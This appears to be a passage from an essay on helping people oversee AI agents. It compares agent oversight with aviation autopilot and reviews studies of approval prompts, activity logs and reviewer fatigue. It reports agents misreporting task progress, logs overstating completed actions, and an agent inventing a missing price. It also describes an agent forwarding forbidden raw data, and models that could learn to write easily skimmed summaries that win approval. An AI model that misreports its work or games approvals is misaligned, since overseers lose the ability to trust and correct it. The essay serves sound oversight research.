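A display that showed only the first row would look normal at 10:21, just as level flight looked normal to the Boeing 747 pilots whose aircraft was in the wrong vertical navigation mode.

The manager can now remove the new access and let the agent carry on with the copy, send the 90 corrections to the copy, or allow this one change to the live data. She can also stop the agent, but that would delay work that was going well.

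The entries on permissions should come from the software that controls access, not from the agent's description of itself. The agent's next action is harder to show because, although a plan gives early notice, the agent may depart from it. The software can identify the action with certainty only when the agent submits a request, so it has to hold that request long enough for the manager to respond.

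To test the display, researchers could pause the run and ask overseers what the agent will do next, much as Sarter and Woods questioned pilots in the simulator. One group would use this display and another an ordinary activity log. Some runs should include a permission change and others none, so that overseers can't do well by always expecting one.

Overseers could give their predictions as probabilities, which researchers can grade with the Brier score:

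score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An overseer who puts the chance that an agent will change the live database at 10 percent scores 0.81 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't.

An AI agent may also act differently each time it starts from the same point. Suppose researchers restart it 20 times at 10:21, with the hold switched off in a test system, and it changes the live data in 14 runs. The best possible forecast is then 70 percent, which scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 10 percent averages 0.57. An overseer who scores close to 0.21 understands the agent about as well as anyone can from that point.

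*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) provides a simple precedent, in which people watched scripted characters move around a grid and then predicted their next five steps. A test of oversight would also need to record what people do, since someone may predict a harmful action and still approve it.

### Plans that look reasonable

Researchers have tested several kinds of feedback, but none of the experiments below tested this whole combination. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. They varied how much people could take part in the planning and the execution.

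Taking part helped people repair faulty plans and fix mistakes during execution, but it did not make their trust match the quality of the results. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and sometimes made the plan worse. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to plans than of how good agents' plans are now.

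### Approval requests

Many agents ask for permission before they act. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users approved actions automatically, because otherwise they could face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

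Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what an approval request should show. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

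Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
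| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which required more time and effort from them. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. After adjustment, people whose display stated it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

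In ordinary work, probably far fewer than half of an agent's requests are unsafe. If 10 in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer performing at the rates for the best display would reject about eight of those 10, along with about 140 of the 990 safe requests. Roughly 95 percent of the rejections would be false alarms, and the reviewer might soon start approving everything.

The researchers also tested the software that works out an action's combined effect. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so some dangerous requests would reach the reviewer without a warning. When the software blocked suspicious actions itself, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent. This test was different from the user study, but the result suggests that software should enforce clear rules directly and leave the requests that need judgment to people.

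Telling users about the dangers may not be enough to make them review agents' actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents had about 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review, after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey can't show that awareness caused the difference. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one had become more cautious after reading "horror stories", while another paid less attention as the requests became familiar.

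### Activity logs and progress reports

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once, with a detailed log and screenshots for each. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

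Participants found the logs long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. They asked for clearer marking of changes to the plan, a way to go back to a specific step and continue from there, and more options than accepting or rejecting an action. These requests closely match the requirements for announcing changes and allowing redirection.

With shorter summaries, the problem was instead that people often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. In the second study, participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65 percent when shown a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays.

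In the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy was 77 percent, against 73 percent with the ordinary log, but with only 12 people that difference doesn't mean much. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, however, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspected that the green check marks partly caused this. They had written the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement could get a check mark because the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

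Agents can misreport something as basic as how far along a task is. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had models in simulated customer-service tasks label each reply with the current stage of the work, then compared the labels with the actual state of the system. GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 were right at least 87 percent of the time before acting and after finishing, but no more than 12 percent of the time in between. Most of their wrong labels named a stage the task had already passed. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, was right every time in the middle of a task, once the researchers allowed for a formatting error, but only 48 percent of the time at the end.

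The study didn't involve human overseers, and a model that mislabels a stage may still do the task well. Still, the mislabeling is a good reason to base a progress display on recorded actions. Magentic-UI's log had a similar fault in the aquarium study. In another of that study's tasks, the log listed three items added to a restaurant order when the cart contained two, and the participant believed it.

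### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

A good display helps only if the person overseeing the agent is able to use it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They extend Bainbridge's argument about automation and skill to people who approve agents' actions. These people get less practice at the work itself, have more to read than they can absorb, and grow tired of repeated requests for approval. If developers then train models on users' approvals, the training treats a tired reviewer's quick "yes" as success, and the models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

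Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on lost skills concerns people who use AI systems for tasks such as writing essays, so it doesn't show how much supervising an agent for months changes someone's judgment. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the researchers reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. This explains why overseeing agents is harder, but people might still get better at it. Several of Magentic-UI's users expected to learn with time where it needed checking. Pilots' experience suggests some caution about that, since they still had gaps in their knowledge of rarely used functions after a thousand hours of flying.

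One proposed remedy, planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether reviewers catch them, could also test the argument. Researchers did something similar when they showed the 747 pilots false modes. Repeating the test over several months, with a comparison group that does the same work without agents, would show whether reviewers get worse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse. They also suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

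Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a job that organizations must assign to particular people and train them for. Those people must understand when to step in and have the means to do so, and their oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper divides the work into at least three layers. In the database example, the manager would provide real-time oversight by responding to the permission change. The developers would provide systemic oversight by reviewing many runs and finding that such changes often go unnoticed. A compliance officer would check that the company follows the law and its contracts. The framework makes it harder to leave everything to the manager, but it doesn't establish how many errors she can catch.

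### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had already applied aviation's experience to AI assistants in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2024). They warned that relying too much on automation reduces vigilance and erodes skills, and argued that the person should remain the pilot, with the AI in a supporting role. But agents differ from autoflight systems in ways that affect which lessons carry over.

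An autoflight system has a finite set of modes, each specified by engineers, but an AI agent's behavior is learned, and no manual can list everything it might do. This weakens the case for teaching overseers the system's logic, which helped pilots in Feary's experiment. Klein and colleagues had already observed that more adaptable agents may be less predictable. But an agent's permissions are still finite, and ordinary software enforces them. Showing overseers those limits therefore becomes more important, because they can know what the agent is unable to do even when they can't predict what it will do.

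Pilots also train for a particular type of aircraft and take regular checks, whereas most users of agents have no comparable training, and the products change often. Aviation's reliance on training and procedures is therefore a poor model for consumer products, though a company could train employees who oversee agents in high-risk work. Clear feedback is more important for untrained users, since even trained pilots misread short codes.

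Two pilots normally supervise one aircraft, but one person may supervise many agents. Suppose someone oversees eight agents and each needs a decision every five minutes. At 33 seconds per decision, the median for the best display in the approval study, the decisions take almost four and a half minutes of every five. With the full log, at 39 seconds, they take more than five minutes and the requests pile up. Continuous monitoring, which the ATSB recommended to crews, isn't realistic under these conditions. Which events interrupt the overseer matters more. There is little direct evidence on this, because people in the Magentic-UI study ran three tasks at once but were not compared with people running one.

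Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent can usually wait. A database correction, for example, can often be delayed an hour without harm. Sarter and Woods doubted that requiring consent made sense in a cockpit, but it is more practical for agents, provided the software asks only about actions that matter. This advantage disappears if the agent has permission to act without asking, because it may do the damage in seconds.

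Agents can also explain themselves in words, so they can answer the questions that Norman said pilots had to work out alone. But a fluent wrong answer may be worse than no answer if it persuades the overseer to stop checking, and the reasoning a model displays is not always a reliable guide to what produced its actions. An explanation can help an overseer decide what to look at, but the display should keep it separate from the record of what the agent has done and is permitted to do.
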